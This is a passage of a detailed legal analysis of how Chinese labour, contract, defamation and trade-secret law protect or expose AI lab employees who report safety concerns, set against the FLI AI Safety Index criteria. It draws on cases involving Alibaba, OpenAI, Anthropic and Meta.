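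The sick-leave case that Guantao discusses shows how uncertain and slow it can be to challenge a dismissal. Alibaba dismissed an employee surnamed Ding who had taken sick leave and travelled to Brazil. The arbitrators and two courts found the dismissal unlawful because company rules did not restrict where staff could spend sick leave, and they ordered Alibaba to keep him on. Beijing's high court then reversed the result, holding that he had violated company rules and the principle of good faith. The dispute had lasted four and a half years. An employee cannot assume that conduct is protected because company rules don't mention it, and a researcher who wins her first hearing may still be far from a final ruling.

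If the dismissal is unlawful, Article 48 gives the employee a choice. She can demand her job back, and the company must continue the contract unless that has become impossible. Otherwise Article 87 entitles her to double severance. Severance is normally one month's pay for each year of service, with a cap for high earners, so the compensation is:

2 × years of service × the lower of her monthly pay and three times the local average monthly wage

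A period of six months or more counts as a full year, and a shorter period counts as half a year. If the cap on pay applies, at most 12 years count.

The cap matters for AI researchers because they earn a lot. In an invented example, a researcher earns 100,000 yuan a month, has worked at the lab for three years, and lives where the average monthly wage is 12,000 yuan. The cap limits the monthly wage used in the calculation to 36,000 yuan, so she would receive 2 × 3 × 36,000 = 216,000 yuan, or about two months of her own pay. Without the cap she would receive 600,000 yuan. A well-funded lab could treat 216,000 yuan as a modest price for removing a critic, so the right to return to her job is worth more to her than the money.

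These remedies cover only one kind of retaliation, dismissal. Both sides must agree in writing to any change to the employment contract, so an employee could also contest a demotion that altered its terms. The law offers her less protection against a manager who gives her dull projects or leaves her out of meetings. A Chinese company could explicitly ban these smaller reprisals in its policy.

### What the Labor Law adds on retaliation

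Article 101 of the Labor Law requires the labour department or another relevant authority to fine an employer that retaliates against informants, and the people responsible face prosecution if the case amounts to a crime. The article doesn't specify the amount of the fine, which goes to the state. The article itself does not provide compensation or reinstatement for the informant.

The article's reach is also uncertain because it does not specify what the informant must have reported. The same sentence, however, penalises employers that obstruct labour inspections. Article 88 of the Labor Law gives everyone the right to expose violations of labour rules, and Article 79 of the Labor Contract Law gives everyone the right to report violations of that law and promises rewards for valuable reports. Read together, these provisions most naturally protect someone who reports unpaid overtime, missing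 insurance contributions or unlawful contracts.

The researcher's complaint is different. Both statutes also let workers report conditions that endanger their own life or health, but a model that helps strangers carry out cyberattacks does not endanger her at work. To be protected, she would have to persuade the authorities to read "informants" in Article 101 more broadly than its context suggests. A colleague who reported illegal overtime on the same project to the labour department would have a much stronger claim to protection.

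### Do these rules amount to whistleblower protection?

Law firms differ on how much protection Chinese labour law gives whistleblowers. CMS says the law has no statutory protection aimed at preventing the dismissal of whistleblowers or discrimination against them. Chambers agrees that there is no separate regime for people who report wrongdoing inside private companies, but sees "baseline protection" for employees who report illegal employment practices. It argues that the right to report such practices implies confidentiality and freedom from retaliation, and that an employer's general duty of care extends to employees who report misconduct in good faith. An employer who fails to protect them, it says, may face civil liability or lose a labour dispute.

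According to World Law Group, China has no overarching whistleblowing law, but several statutes contain relevant provisions. Some sectors, such as work safety and securities, have stronger rules of their own.

Chambers has the better argument on labour complaints, because CMS's answer does not account for Article 101, which explicitly penalises retaliation. But CMS is closer to the truth on AI safety, since the baseline that Chambers describes covers illegal employment practices, and withholding the results of a safety test is not one. The duty of care could cover the researcher, but Chambers cites no statute or judgment that applies it that way.

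FLI tells reviewers in its summary that China has no such framework. This is therefore fair on AI safety, but a reviewer could easily take it to mean that a Chinese lab may fire a critic freely. Ordinary dismissal law protects the critic by requiring the lab to prove a permitted ground for dismissal, whether or not the critic has reported anything.

### The Alibaba dismissals of 2021

Alibaba's treatment of an employee who accused her manager and a client of sexual assault shows how a company can use its rules against someone who speaks out. The employee, whom the press identified only by her surname, Zhou, said the assaults happened on a business trip in July 2021. By her account in The China Project's *Did Alibaba retaliate by firing woman who spoke out* (2021), she reported them to senior people in her department, who ignored her and told her she was "unfit" for her job. In August she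 handed out leaflets in the company cafeteria and posted an 8,000-word account on the internal forum.

Two senior executives resigned over the affair, which the chief executive called a humiliation. Within weeks, Alibaba dismissed ten of Zhou's colleagues. People familiar with the matter told Fortune (2021) that the ten had taken screenshots of Zhou's post, removed the watermarks showing their staff IDs and shared the images publicly. The company considered this a breach of its strict policy on forum content.

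Alibaba dismissed Zhou herself on 25 November, more than three months after her post. In the dismissal letter, an Alibaba affiliate in Hangzhou said that her leaflets, protest and posts had spread false information and broken the code of conduct. People Matters' *Alibaba fires employee who brought sexual harassment complaint* identifies the rule as a ban on publishing "inappropriate remarks". She received no severance, which fits a dismissal for fault under Article 39. Alibaba wrote that she had turned down its offers to pay for legal help and counselling, and that talks about her departure had failed because she would not engage. Zhou replied that she had repeatedly asked for extended leave, and that the company had no right to dismiss her.

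Some of the information may have been false. Fortune's *Alibaba fires the employee who accused her manager of sexual assault* (2021) reported that police findings appeared to contradict certain details. In September, prosecutors dropped the case against the manager because they found that he had committed "forcible indecency" but that it was not serious enough to be a crime. But more than ten months after Zhou went public, a court in Jinan sentenced the client to 18 months in prison for forcible indecency, according to The China Project's *Alibaba sexual assault case finally ends in conviction*. The court found that he had taken advantage of her intoxication and violated her will several times. His wife said he would appeal.

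The conviction supported a central part of Zhou's account, but it did not determine whether Alibaba had dismissed her lawfully. The press accounts mention no arbitration claim, so the dismissal may never have been legally tested. In arbitration, Alibaba would have had to prove which statements were false and why they amounted to a serious breach. It could also have relied on the manner of her protest, and a rule against "inappropriate remarks" can cover true statements as well as false ones. FLI's good-faith criterion protects people who get details wrong, but a company would also have to make clear that such a rule does not apply to reports of wrongdoing.

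Li Yonghe, the former head of Zhou's unit, filed the defamation suit and insisted that he had not ignored her complaint. The China Project dates the suit to late November, and the Future of Life Institute to December. Zhou asked for the proceedings to be suspended, and the reports do not give an outcome.

Alibaba later set up a hotline and a team of senior women executives to investigate sexual harassment. This addressed a weakness, because Zhou had first complained to people in her own department. These measures would not obviously help an Alibaba Cloud engineer with a concern about an AI model.

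### The letter about Huawei's Pangu model

One possible whistleblowing case from inside a Chinese AI lab concerns Huawei, which the Index does not grade. In July 2025 an anonymous analysis argued that one of Huawei's Pangu models was suspiciously similar to a model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied copying it. An open letter then appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub, in which someone claiming to work on the Pangu team accused colleagues of retraining competitors' models and presenting them as Huawei's own.

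The letter and Huawei's denial are public. The writer is anonymous, and the letter alone does not prove that the writer worked at Huawei or that the allegations are true. It concerns honesty about a model's origin rather than a dangerous capability, although FLI does have a criterion on deceiving the public. The case is also weak evidence about how well whistleblowers are protected, because a company cannot openly dismiss someone it has not identified, and anonymity may have been the only protection the writer trusted.

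### What an empty track record is worth

The Index's track records for DeepSeek and Z.ai are empty. For a concern at either company to appear there, an employee would have to notice a problem and raise it, the company would have to handle it badly enough for someone to go public, and the story would have to stay online long enough for a researcher to find it.

A whistleblowing case can drop out of public view at several stages. Staff who saw Alibaba dismiss ten people over screenshots may decide to say nothing. Others may accept severance and leave by agreement, as Alibaba wanted Zhou to do, or their contracts may not be renewed. Censors can also remove accounts that do get published. Fortune described the open online debate about Zhou as an unusual concession in a country that had fiercely censored earlier #MeToo cases.

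The number of recorded cases also depends on company size. Alibaba had more than 250,000 full-time employees at the time of the scandal, and FLI records one case there. At that rate, a company with 1,000 employees would be expected to have about 0.004 cases. One case is a poor basis for a rate, but the comparison shows that a small lab could easily have no recorded cases, regardless of how it treats critics.

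A clean record is stronger evidence that a lab doesn't suppress safety concerns if suppression would be likely to become public. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that a lab suppresses them. A clean record should lower her estimate to about 29% if suppression would become public 60% of the time, but only to about 49% if it would become public 5% of the time. The second assumption seems more realistic for a small Chinese lab, so reviewers should give DeepSeek and Z.ai very little credit for their clean records, and no blame.

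The same reasoning applies to long records of complaints. FLI's entries for Google include a lawsuit in Florida and employment tribunal claims in Britain, one of which a tribunal rejected. Google has many more employees than DeepSeek, and they work in countries where such disputes readily reach the press. Some of the difference between the two companies' records therefore comes from how easily outsiders can learn of a complaint. An anonymous staff survey, or a yearly count of internal reports and their outcomes, would be better evidence, and Chinese labour law does not prevent DeepSeek or Z.ai from publishing either.

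## Non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses in Chinese employment contracts

A company that cannot easily dismiss an employee who criticizes it can try to use a contract to keep the employee quiet. On FLI's criterion for safety exceptions to such contracts, Anthropic and Google DeepMind scored 9 out of 10, OpenAI scored 7, and the other six companies scored 0.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox on the agreement that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. She wrote that it forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed (quoted in Willison, 2024).

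OpenAI's leverage was vested equity, a stake in the company that employees had already earned through past work. Anyone who refused to sign the agreement, or who signed and later broke it, could lose all of that equity, which Piper thought was likely to be worth millions of dollars. This differs from the common practice of offering departing staff extra money for a promise of silence, which they can decline without losing anything they already have.

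Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said the provision should never have been in its documents and that he had not known about it, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reported that papers later leaked to Vox showed that Altman and other senior executives had signed documents containing the equity terms. His signature does not prove that he had read the clause. Even if OpenAI never used the clause, it could deter former employees from speaking, because they could not know that it would not be used against them.

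Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It dropped the non-disparagement clause from its exit paperwork and released former staff from it "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Former staff therefore remained bound if their agreements also barred OpenAI from criticising them.

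Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), staff are now "always free to report concerns to an outside authority" without telling the company first. Unauthorised leaks to the media are still misconduct, as is taking documents out of OpenAI's IT systems unless the law protects doing so. In the post announcing the policy, OpenAI (2026) added that current and former employees still may not reveal trade secrets, subject to their right to make protected disclosures.

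In July 2024, Anthropic also gave up non-disparagement clauses. McCandlish, one of its cofounders, wrote that the company had never tied them to vested equity, but had put them in its standard severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. It had been removing them since 1 June. Anthropic promised not to enforce old clauses against people who raised safety concerns, and said that anyone who had signed one was free to say so. McCandlish regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" on that point. A reader replied that the agreements they had seen were not unclear and expressly forbade people to mention the clause.

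### Meta and Sarah Wynn-Williams

Unlike OpenAI, Meta has enforced its non-disparagement clause, which Sarah Wynn-Williams signed in a severance agreement after Meta fired her in 2017. The emergency order over her memoir, *Careless People* (2025), covers disparaging remarks even if she believes they are true, according to The Washington Times (2025).

Wynn-Williams sued in June 2026 to have the order lifted and the severance agreement cancelled, arguing that she had signed under duress. *‘Careless People’ author claims Meta surveilled her for a year* (Ortutay, 2026) reports her allegations that Meta's representatives attended her public appearances and photographed her, and that Meta objected to a British festival panel on which she had sat in silence, because the other panellists were critics of the company. Meta calls the book "riddled with false claims" and says she accepted a large payment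 in return for her promise. Meta puts the payment at $780,000, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*. The order was still in force in early December 2026 (Wilkins, 2026, *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets*).

Meta can win under a non-disparagement clause without settling whether the book was false, which a court would have had to consider if Meta had sued for defamation.

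OpenAI used exit papers and equity, and Meta used a severance agreement, rather than ordinary employment contracts. The difference matters in China, where the law limits employment contracts much more tightly than agreements that people sign when they leave.

### What a Chinese employment contract can demand

Articles 23 to 26 of the Labor Contract Law set most of the limits on these clauses. Under Article 23, an employer and employee can agree that the employee will protect the employer's trade secrets and confidential matters related to intellectual property. They can also agree to a non-compete clause, which stops the employee from joining or starting a competing business after leaving.

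Under Article 25, a contract can require an employee to pay a penalty only if she leaves early after the company has paid for special training or if she breaks a non-compete clause. The table shows how this affects each kind of term.

| Term in the employment contract | Can the contract set a penalty for the employee? | Does it apply after she leaves? |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment for special training (Article 22) | Yes, up to the cost of the training | Only if she leaves before the agreed period ends |
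| Non-compete (Articles 23 and 24) | Yes | For up to two years, with monthly pay |
| Confidentiality (Article 23) | Probably not, but the company can claim losses that it proves | Yes, and the company need not pay for it |
| Non-disparagement | No | The law does not address it |

The answer on confidentiality is only "probably not" because Article 25 refers to Article 23 as a whole. A company could argue that the reference covers confidentiality too. But the only penalty in Article 23 is for breaking a non-compete, so the narrower reading is more natural.

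The law on non-disparagement is clearer. A penalty of $50,000 per critical remark in a Beijing lab's employment contract would be void, but the lab could still include a promise not to disparage it and discipline employees who broke that promise. The threat of dismissal may be enough while a researcher works there. After she leaves, the lab would have to prove what her criticism had cost it, which is difficult because companies gain and lose customers for many reasons.

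Article 26 makes a term void on any of three grounds:

- One side used fraud or coercion, or exploited the other's difficulties, to get agreement.
- The employer uses the term to escape its legal responsibilities or to deny the employee her rights.
- The term breaks a mandatory rule in a law or State Council regulation.

The second ground may help an employee who wants to criticise her employer if she can identify a right that the clause denies her. China's constitution guarantees freedom of speech, but courts do not decide contract disputes on the basis of the constitution, so she would need a right from an ordinary statute. A statutory right to report to the authorities is much easier to find than a statutory right to give a newspaper interview.

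A void clause can also deter people for years. An arbitration committee or court has to decide that it is void, and an employee who has never heard of Article 26 is likely to obey what she signed. This is one reason to include an explicit exception in the contract even where the law would provide one.

Employees in China have a general duty of confidentiality even without a written term, according to Lewis Silkin's *Employment Law In China* (2025), although the firm advises employers to include one. Removing the confidentiality clause would therefore not completely free an employee to speak, and a useful exception would have to cover the general duty as well as the clause.

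### Non-compete clauses as leverage

A non-compete clause does not govern what a former employee may tell a regulator, but it can still give a company power over her. A lab could offer to release her from the clause if she keeps quiet, or enforce it strictly against a critic but not against a colleague who left without complaint.

Under Article 24, companies can impose non-competes only on senior managers, senior technical staff and others with a duty of confidentiality. Lewis Silkin puts the minimum monthly compensation under national law at 30% of salary, with higher standards in some places. The researcher in the earlier example, who earns 100,000 yuan a month, would receive at least 30,000 yuan a month under a two-year restriction, or at least 720,000 yuan in total. That is more than three times her compensation for an unlawful dismissal, but she could not work in her field while she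 received it.

The Supreme People's Court tightened the rules on non-competes in its second interpretation on labour disputes, which took effect on 1 September 2025. According to a law-firm summary on Mondaq, a non-compete is now enforceable only if the employee had actual access to trade secrets or confidential information. Employers don't have to pay separately for a non-compete that applies during employment, but courts may refuse to enforce an excessive one. The interpretation helps an office assistant whose employer used the same template for everyone, but it does little for a researcher who tests unreleased models, since she plainly has access to secrets.

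Days later, on 4 September, the general office of the Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security issued compliance guidelines on non-competes. The guidelines are meant to balance protecting trade secrets against employees' freedom to choose their work. Unlike the interpretation, they do not bind courts, but a lab that ignored them would find it harder to argue that its non-compete clause is reasonable.

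Work on AI safety may fall outside a non-compete. Article 24 concerns employers that compete in the same kind of product or business, so a researcher who moved to a university or a nonprofit that evaluates models would have a good argument that she was not competing. Her argument would be much weaker if the nonprofit belonged to a rival developer.

### Agreements signed on the way out

Dismissals are hard to defend in China, so employers have good reason to negotiate departures. Lewis Silkin notes that they commonly offer more than the statutory severance, and they can ask for silence in return.

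Courts generally uphold these separation agreements. The Supreme People's Court's first interpretation on labour disputes, in force since 2021, treats them as valid if they break no mandatory rule and involve no fraud, coercion or exploitation of a party's difficulties. A court can cancel an agreement that is manifestly unfair or based on a serious misunderstanding.

It is less clear whether Article 25's ban on penalties applies to a separation agreement. An employee could point out that the article covers agreements between employers and employees and isn't limited to the original contract. The company could answer that she was no longer under its control when she signed, had a free choice, and was paid for her promise.

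A careful company would avoid the dispute by making part of the payment conditional. Suppose the researcher, with three years' service, agrees to leave at the lab's request. At the capped monthly rate of 36,000 yuan, the law entitles her to 108,000 yuan in severance. The lab offers her 600,000 yuan in total if she promises never to criticise it, paid in instalments that stop if she breaks the promise. The lab cannot safely attach this condition to the first 108,000 yuan, because it owes her that anyway. The other 492,000 yuan is voluntary, so she would find it harder to argue that the condition takes away a right.

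That arrangement resembles Meta's more than OpenAI's. She can remain free to speak by refusing the extra money. If she accepts it and regrets it years later, she may be too late to challenge the agreement, because employment claims generally have to start within a year. Wynn-Williams signed her agreement in 2017 and sued in 2026.

### Share options

Share options give an employee the right to buy company shares at a fixed price. At a fast-growing AI company, they may be worth far more than severance, and the rules in the Labor Contract Law may not apply to them.

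An option plan is often a separate contract, sometimes with a parent company that does not employ the person. If the parent is abroad, the plan may specify foreign law and foreign arbitration. Chinese courts have disagreed on whether disputes over such plans are employment disputes or ordinary commercial ones.

If a court treats the options as pay, a clause that cancels them when an employee criticizes the company looks like a penalty that Article 25 forbids, or a term that denies the employee her rights. If it treats the plan as an ordinary contract, she has to rely on the Civil Code, China's general statute on private law. The code lets courts reduce a penalty that greatly exceeds the actual loss, and it voids standard terms that unreasonably restrict the other party's main rights. These rules offer some protection, but a judge would have to decide whether the penalty is excessive or the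 term unreasonable, whereas Article 25 is a flat ban.

Whether the employee had already earned the options would probably matter too. Nearly every option plan allows a company to withhold future options from someone who leaves. Cancelling earned options because she criticised the company is closer to taking back wages.

The incentive to stay quiet is likely to be strongest shortly before a company lists its shares, when staff expect a large payment but cannot yet sell their shares. DeepSeek is reportedly preparing to list. Z.ai is already listed, so an employee there can use the share price to work out how much a forfeiture clause would cost her.

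### Promises not to go to the authorities

A clause that barred an employee from reporting to the government would be easier to challenge than one that barred her from criticising the company in public. Simmons & Simmons' *Whistleblowing in the People's Republic of China* (2015) says that any term in which an employee agrees in advance not to complain to the labour bureau is void. The guide is old, but this point fits Article 26, because labour law gives everyone the right to report violations to the labour authorities.

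Simmons & Simmons limit the statement to the labour bureau, which handles matters such as pay, working hours and social insurance. The same reasoning should apply wherever a statute gives people a right to report. The Criminal Procedure Law, for example, gives people both a right and a duty to report suspected crimes to the police, prosecutors or courts. A confidentiality clause that forbade such reports would break a mandatory rule, and a court would be unlikely to enforce it.

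The argument weakens when the conduct is dangerous but breaks no law. If the lab in Beijing had no legal duty to disclose its test results, the researcher might not be reporting a violation. She would then have to argue that silencing her offended "public order and good morals", a general ground on which the Civil Code voids agreements. A judge could accept that argument if the model helps people attack power stations, but the researcher would be taking a considerable risk. A 2020 draft of trade-secret rules would have solved part of this problem by requiring contracts to include an exception for reports.

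The words "in advance" also leave a gap, because they cover only terms signed before a dispute exists. Once the researcher has complained, the lab may offer to settle, and people can generally settle claims about their own pay or dismissal. Her concern about the model is different because the outsiders at risk have no say in the settlement. A promise to withhold evidence of a crime should still be void, but a promise not to pursue a complaint about a reckless but lawful release might be enforceable.

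### Reputation and defamation law

A former employee who never signed a non-disparagement clause can still be sued. Under the Civil Code, companies as well as people have a right to reputation, and Article 1024 forbids anyone to infringe it by insult or defamation. A court can order someone who does so to stop, apologise and pay compensation.

Article 1025 protects news reporting and public scrutiny in the public interest. It does not protect someone who fabricates or distorts facts, uses insulting language, or passes on seriously false information without reasonable checks. The researcher could argue that a post about hidden test results was scrutiny in the public interest. She would have a better case if she had seen the results herself than if she had only repeated what her colleague said.

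To defend her statement that the lab hid failed tests, she needs to show that tests failed. The best proof is the results themselves, which she has promised to keep confidential. The lab can call her claim unfounded if she leaves them out, or accuse her of leaking its secrets if she publishes them.

Defamation can also be a crime under Article 246 of the Criminal Law, which sets a penalty of up to three years in prison for fabricating facts to defame someone if the circumstances are serious. Under a 2013 judicial interpretation, a false online post counts as serious once it has 5,000 views or 500 reposts. A post about a well-known AI company could pass both figures within an hour. The victim usually has to bring the case, but the state can prosecute if the defamation seriously harms public order or national interests.

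The researcher should not be convicted for misreading a test, because an honest mistake is not fabrication. The article protects individuals, such as the manager she names, while a separate offence in Article 221 protects companies. That offence covers fabricated claims that damage a business's reputation and carries up to two years in prison. Even a weak accusation can frighten someone who has just lost her job and would have to pay for a lawyer.

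Alibaba dismissed Zhou in 2021, partly for damaging its reputation, which shows that a company may have little need for a non-disparagement clause. Li Yonghe brought his own defamation suit against her. An exception in Alibaba's contracts could have restrained the company, but it could not have taken away his right to sue.

### What is known about Chinese AI companies' contracts

Very little is known about the clauses that the three graded Chinese companies use. None of them answered the Future of Life Institute's survey question about these clauses, and the institute found no public disputes over them at DeepSeek or Z.ai.

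Chinese AI companies very likely use confidentiality clauses, since law firms routinely recommend them. It is not known whether they also use non-disparagement clauses or make share options conditional on silence. The lack of disputes is poor evidence that they don't, because such agreements can themselves be secret. OpenAI's agreement forbade people to mention it, and it became public only after someone showed it to a journalist.

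### What a safety exception could promise

A Chinese lab could lawfully adopt much of the exception that FLI wants, because most of it waives the company's own rights. The lab could state that no confidentiality or non-disparagement clause, old or new, applies to an honest internal report about safety. It could promise not to discipline anyone who makes such a report, sue them, or cancel their severance or options. It could also let former employees reveal that they had signed such a clause, as Anthropic did.

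The lab could confirm that staff may use every legal right to report to Chinese authorities without asking permission or notifying a manager. It could also permit reports about dangerous conduct that breaks no rule, since the information would usually be the lab's own trade secret and an owner can agree to its disclosure. The policy should name the authorities and specify what staff may hand over, so that researchers know whether they may share test results or only describe them.

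The lab has less freedom when others' interests are involved. It cannot release an employee from duties owed to a customer whose confidential data appears in the tests, or consent to the disclosure of a state secret. It can promise not to sue for defamation over an honest report and not to fund a manager's claim, but it cannot stop a manager from suing at his own expense or a prosecutor from bringing charges.

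A lab's safest promise on public criticism would cover opinions and information already public. The lab could also allow more, such as a summary of safety results after internal and official channels have failed, if it first removed any material the law requires it to protect.

If the exception appears only in the staff handbook, a later separation agreement may override it, and it may not bind a parent company that grants the options. The lab would also need to repeat the exception in its exit documents and have the parent add it to the option plan.

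## Trade-secret law and its exception for reports to state bodies

The Anti-Unfair Competition Law, China's main statute on trade secrets, applies whatever a lab's contracts say. It forbids people to disclose a company's trade secrets in breach of a duty of confidentiality or the company's secrecy requirements. The statute has no exception for whistleblowers, but Article 15(4) of a departmental rule, the *Provisions on the Protection of Trade Secrets*, excuses some disclosures to the authorities. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), which enforces the statute, issued the *Provisions* in February 2026, and they took effect on 1 June.

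### Which AI work counts as a trade secret

Under Article 5 of the Provisions, information is a trade secret if the public does not know it, it has commercial value, and its owner takes suitable measures to protect it. The article names data, algorithms, computer programs and code as examples. The Supreme People's Court's rules for civil trade-secret cases have listed algorithms and data since September 2020, so the change is smaller than a law-firm commentary on Mondaq (2026) suggests. According to the commentary, AI training datasets and records of an algorithm's development can now "unambiguously" qualify.

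Article 7 also protects interim results and data from failed experiments if they have real or potential commercial value. A failed training method is a clear example, because a rival who knew about it could avoid months of wasted effort. Safety tests are a less clear case, because a test that shows a model can carry out a cyberattack has succeeded as an experiment, even though the result is unwelcome. The lab could still argue that its test questions, methods and scores would save a rival time, since Article 7 counts shorter development time as a commercial benefit.

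It would be easier for the researcher in Beijing to argue that the mere finding that the model showed dangerous capabilities is not a trade secret, because it is of little use to a rival. She might still lose, so she should assume that the results are a trade secret. The lab could easily show that it protects them, since signed confidentiality agreements, staff rules, restricted access and activity logs all count as protective measures under Article 9.

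Copying can be an infringement even if nobody else sees the copy. Article 10 covers unauthorised downloads to any email account, cloud drive or device that the company does not control. As Mondaq notes, a company no longer has to wait for a leak before it acts.

Market regulators can confiscate an infringer's illegal gains, order the infringer to stop and impose a fine of 100,000 to 1 million yuan, or 1 million to 5 million yuan in serious cases. A case is serious if, for example, the infringement causes large direct losses, badly disrupts the owner's business or harms the public interest. Individuals face the same fines as companies. For the researcher, who earns 100,000 yuan a month, the fines range from one month's to more than four years' pay.

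### The conditions in Article 15(4)

Article 15 lists acts that generally do not infringe trade secrets, such as discovering the same thing independently. Item 4 covers lawfully disclosing a trade secret to a state body, a statutory body with administrative functions, or the staff of either. The person must be acting on a need, such as the need to expose illegal or criminal acts or to protect national security or the public interest.

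A report needs to serve only one qualifying purpose, and the listed purposes are only examples. The English translation in National Law Review's *China's State Administration for Market Regulation Releases Regulations* (2026) joins them with "and" and omits the Chinese word for "such as", so a reader could think that a report must serve all of them. In the Chinese text, serving the public interest is enough. This helps the researcher, because releasing a dangerous model may not break any law. But the article does not mention honest mistakes. If she had misread the results, she would have to argue that officials should judge the need for her report by what she reasonably believed at the time.

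The exception covers only reports to official bodies. These include statutory bodies, which do administrative work assigned by legislation but sit outside the ordinary ministries. One example is the authority that runs Shenzhen's Qianhai development zone. Government funding alone does not make a research institute an official body. The article does not require the researcher to report to the agency responsible for AI, although a report to the wrong agency may achieve nothing.

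The word "lawfully" is harder to interpret. It could mean that some law must give the person a right or duty to make the report, in which case the researcher could report a suspected crime but perhaps not a reckless release that broke no rule. It could also mean only that she must not break other laws, such as those on state secrets, when she reports. This broader reading fits the rest of the sentence better, because the public-interest purpose would add little if every report needed its own legal basis. SAMR has not said which meaning it intended.

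The word "generally" lets officials find an infringement even when a report meets all the other conditions. It applies to everything in Article 15, including independent discovery, which is a settled defence, so it probably reflects a drafter's caution rather than a limit aimed at whistleblowers. The researcher still cannot treat the exception as a guarantee.

Article 15(4) also covers only disclosure, so if the researcher downloaded the test files to her own laptop to take them to a regulator, the lab could accuse her of obtaining them improperly, whatever she did with them later. It would be safer to describe the results from memory and tell the regulator where the lab keeps the files. The exception also doesn't forbid retaliation. Article 16 requires market regulators to keep the identity of informants confidential, but this protects only people who report the theft of trade secrets, not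 people who disclose secrets to expose a danger.

### Four places to take the test results

The researcher's position depends mostly on whom she tells.

| Recipient | Does Article 15(4) protect her? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese regulator | Probably | The recipient is official, and she acts in the public interest |
| A journalist | No | A newspaper is not a state body |
| A foreign AI safety institute | No | The exception does not extend to foreign governments |
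| The lab's own hotline | She does not need it | The information stays with its owner |

If she reports to a regulator, the main doubts are what "lawfully" means and how she obtained the results. She learned of the suppressed tests from a colleague. If the lab had authorised both of them to see the files, she faces little risk on the second point. But if the colleague had opened a restricted folder for her, the lab could argue that she gained access without permission.

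Disclosing a trade secret to a journalist is much riskier than reporting it to a state body. Article 15(4) makes no exception for someone who goes to the media after reporting to the company and the authorities without success, which is the situation FLI's media criterion covers. The journalist could also be liable, because under Article 14 a third party who obtains or publishes a trade secret infringes it if they knew or should have known that an employee had disclosed it unlawfully.

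The exception does not cover reports to foreign government institutes. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models for dangerous capabilities and would understand the results better than most Chinese agencies, but it is not a state body in the Chinese sense. Sending the results from abroad would not avoid the problem, because Article 29 also covers infringements outside China that disrupt the domestic market and harm a Chinese company's lawful interests.

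Reports to the lab's own hotline do not raise this difficulty. Article 11 defines disclosure as revealing a secret to someone other than its owner or making it public, so a report to the compliance officer is not a disclosure. If an outside firm runs the hotline, the lab has authorised that firm to receive reports. It is less clear whether a report to a parent company is a disclosure, because the parent is a separate legal person. Alibaba Cloud, for example, could remove the doubt by stating in its policy that staff may send confidential material to Alibaba Group's compliance team.

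### How the exception changed in drafting

SAMR published two drafts, in 2020 and 2025, before the final Provisions. The 2020 draft offered whistleblowers considerably more than the Provisions do.

| | 2020 draft, Article 19 | 2025 draft, Article 21 | Final text, Article 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may disclose | Employees, former employees and business partners | The same | Anyone |
| To whom | No limit | State bodies and their staff | State bodies, statutory bodies with administrative functions, and their staff |
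| Why | Environmental protection, public health, public safety, exposing illegal acts, or other public or national interests | Exposing illegal acts, national security, the public interest or similar needs | The same |
| Other conditions | The disclosure must be necessary, and reports of illegal acts to the authorities must be confidential | None | The disclosure must be lawful, and the exception applies only "generally" |
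| Employers' contracts | Must include immunity for reports and a ban on retaliation | No such duty | No such duty |

Under the 2020 draft, the researcher could have gone to a newspaper if she could show that public safety required it. The draft would also have placed an unusual duty on employers to include notice of the right to report in employment contracts, consultancy and confidentiality agreements, non-competes, staff handbooks and severance agreements. A lab that offered her 600,000 yuan to leave quietly would have had to tell her in the same document that she could still report. The draft set no penalty for omitting the notice, but a lab that complied would already have had much of the wording that FLI's criterion on confidentiality clauses looks for.

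Both drafts also denied protection to trade secrets that broke the law or harmed the public interest. Under that provision, the researcher could have argued that hidden evidence of a dangerous model was not a protected secret, whoever received it. The final text drops the provision and keeps only a reference to the State Secrets Law for commercial information that is also a state secret.

The later texts are broader in some respects. They no longer require the disclosure to be necessary or the report to be confidential, and the final version is not limited to employees and business partners. An engineer at an outside contractor who sees the test results could therefore rely on the exception.

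SAMR gave no reason for limiting the recipients or dropping the contract duty. In its 2025 drafting note, it summarises the article as clarifying that "reverse engineering" and other acts do not infringe, and does not mention whistleblowing. According to the note, SAMR began the revision in 2019, paused it in late 2021 while the Anti-Unfair Competition Law was being revised, and resumed it in August 2024 after the Communist Party's leadership called for a system of trade-secret protection. SAMR says it adopted comments on the earlier draft that were reasonable, workable and consistent with higher-ranking law.

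The last of these tests may explain why the contract duty disappeared, because the Anti-Unfair Competition Law does not require employers to put whistleblower terms in their contracts, and SAMR could not create such a duty on its own. But this would not explain the limit on recipients.

Pressure from companies is another possible explanation, though at best a partial one. In China IPR's *SAMR's Draft Trade Secret Rule* (2020), the lawyer Mark Cohen called the 2020 exceptions "potentially broad" and complained that they did not require recipients to protect the information. The Intellectual Property Owners Association, an American trade group, also submitted comments. Mak (2025), in *China SAMR Draft Trade Secret Protection Provision 2025*, finds that SAMR adopted many of the association's comments but rejected most of those on the exceptions. For example, the association wanted whistleblowers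 to report in confidence, but SAMR removed the confidentiality requirement altogether.

Mak, a patent attorney, thought even the 2025 exception was too open, because people could stretch "national security" and "public interest" to justify exposing trade secrets. He describes these grounds as new, although the 2020 draft already covered public and national interests. His concern is weaker when only officials may receive the secret. SAMR's addition of "lawfully" and "generally" would partly address it. A later commentary on Mondaq says the final text follows the amended statute more closely and avoids vague expressions, but "generally" is not a precise term.

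### Would the exception stop a civil suit?

If the lab asked a market regulator to fine the researcher, the officials would have to apply the Provisions, and Article 15(4) could end the case. If they fined her anyway, she could challenge the fine in court. But both Chinese and foreign owners of trade secrets have rarely used administrative enforcement, according to China IPR's *New Trade Secret Protection Rules in China* (2026), so a lab that wanted to punish her would more likely sue or go to the police.

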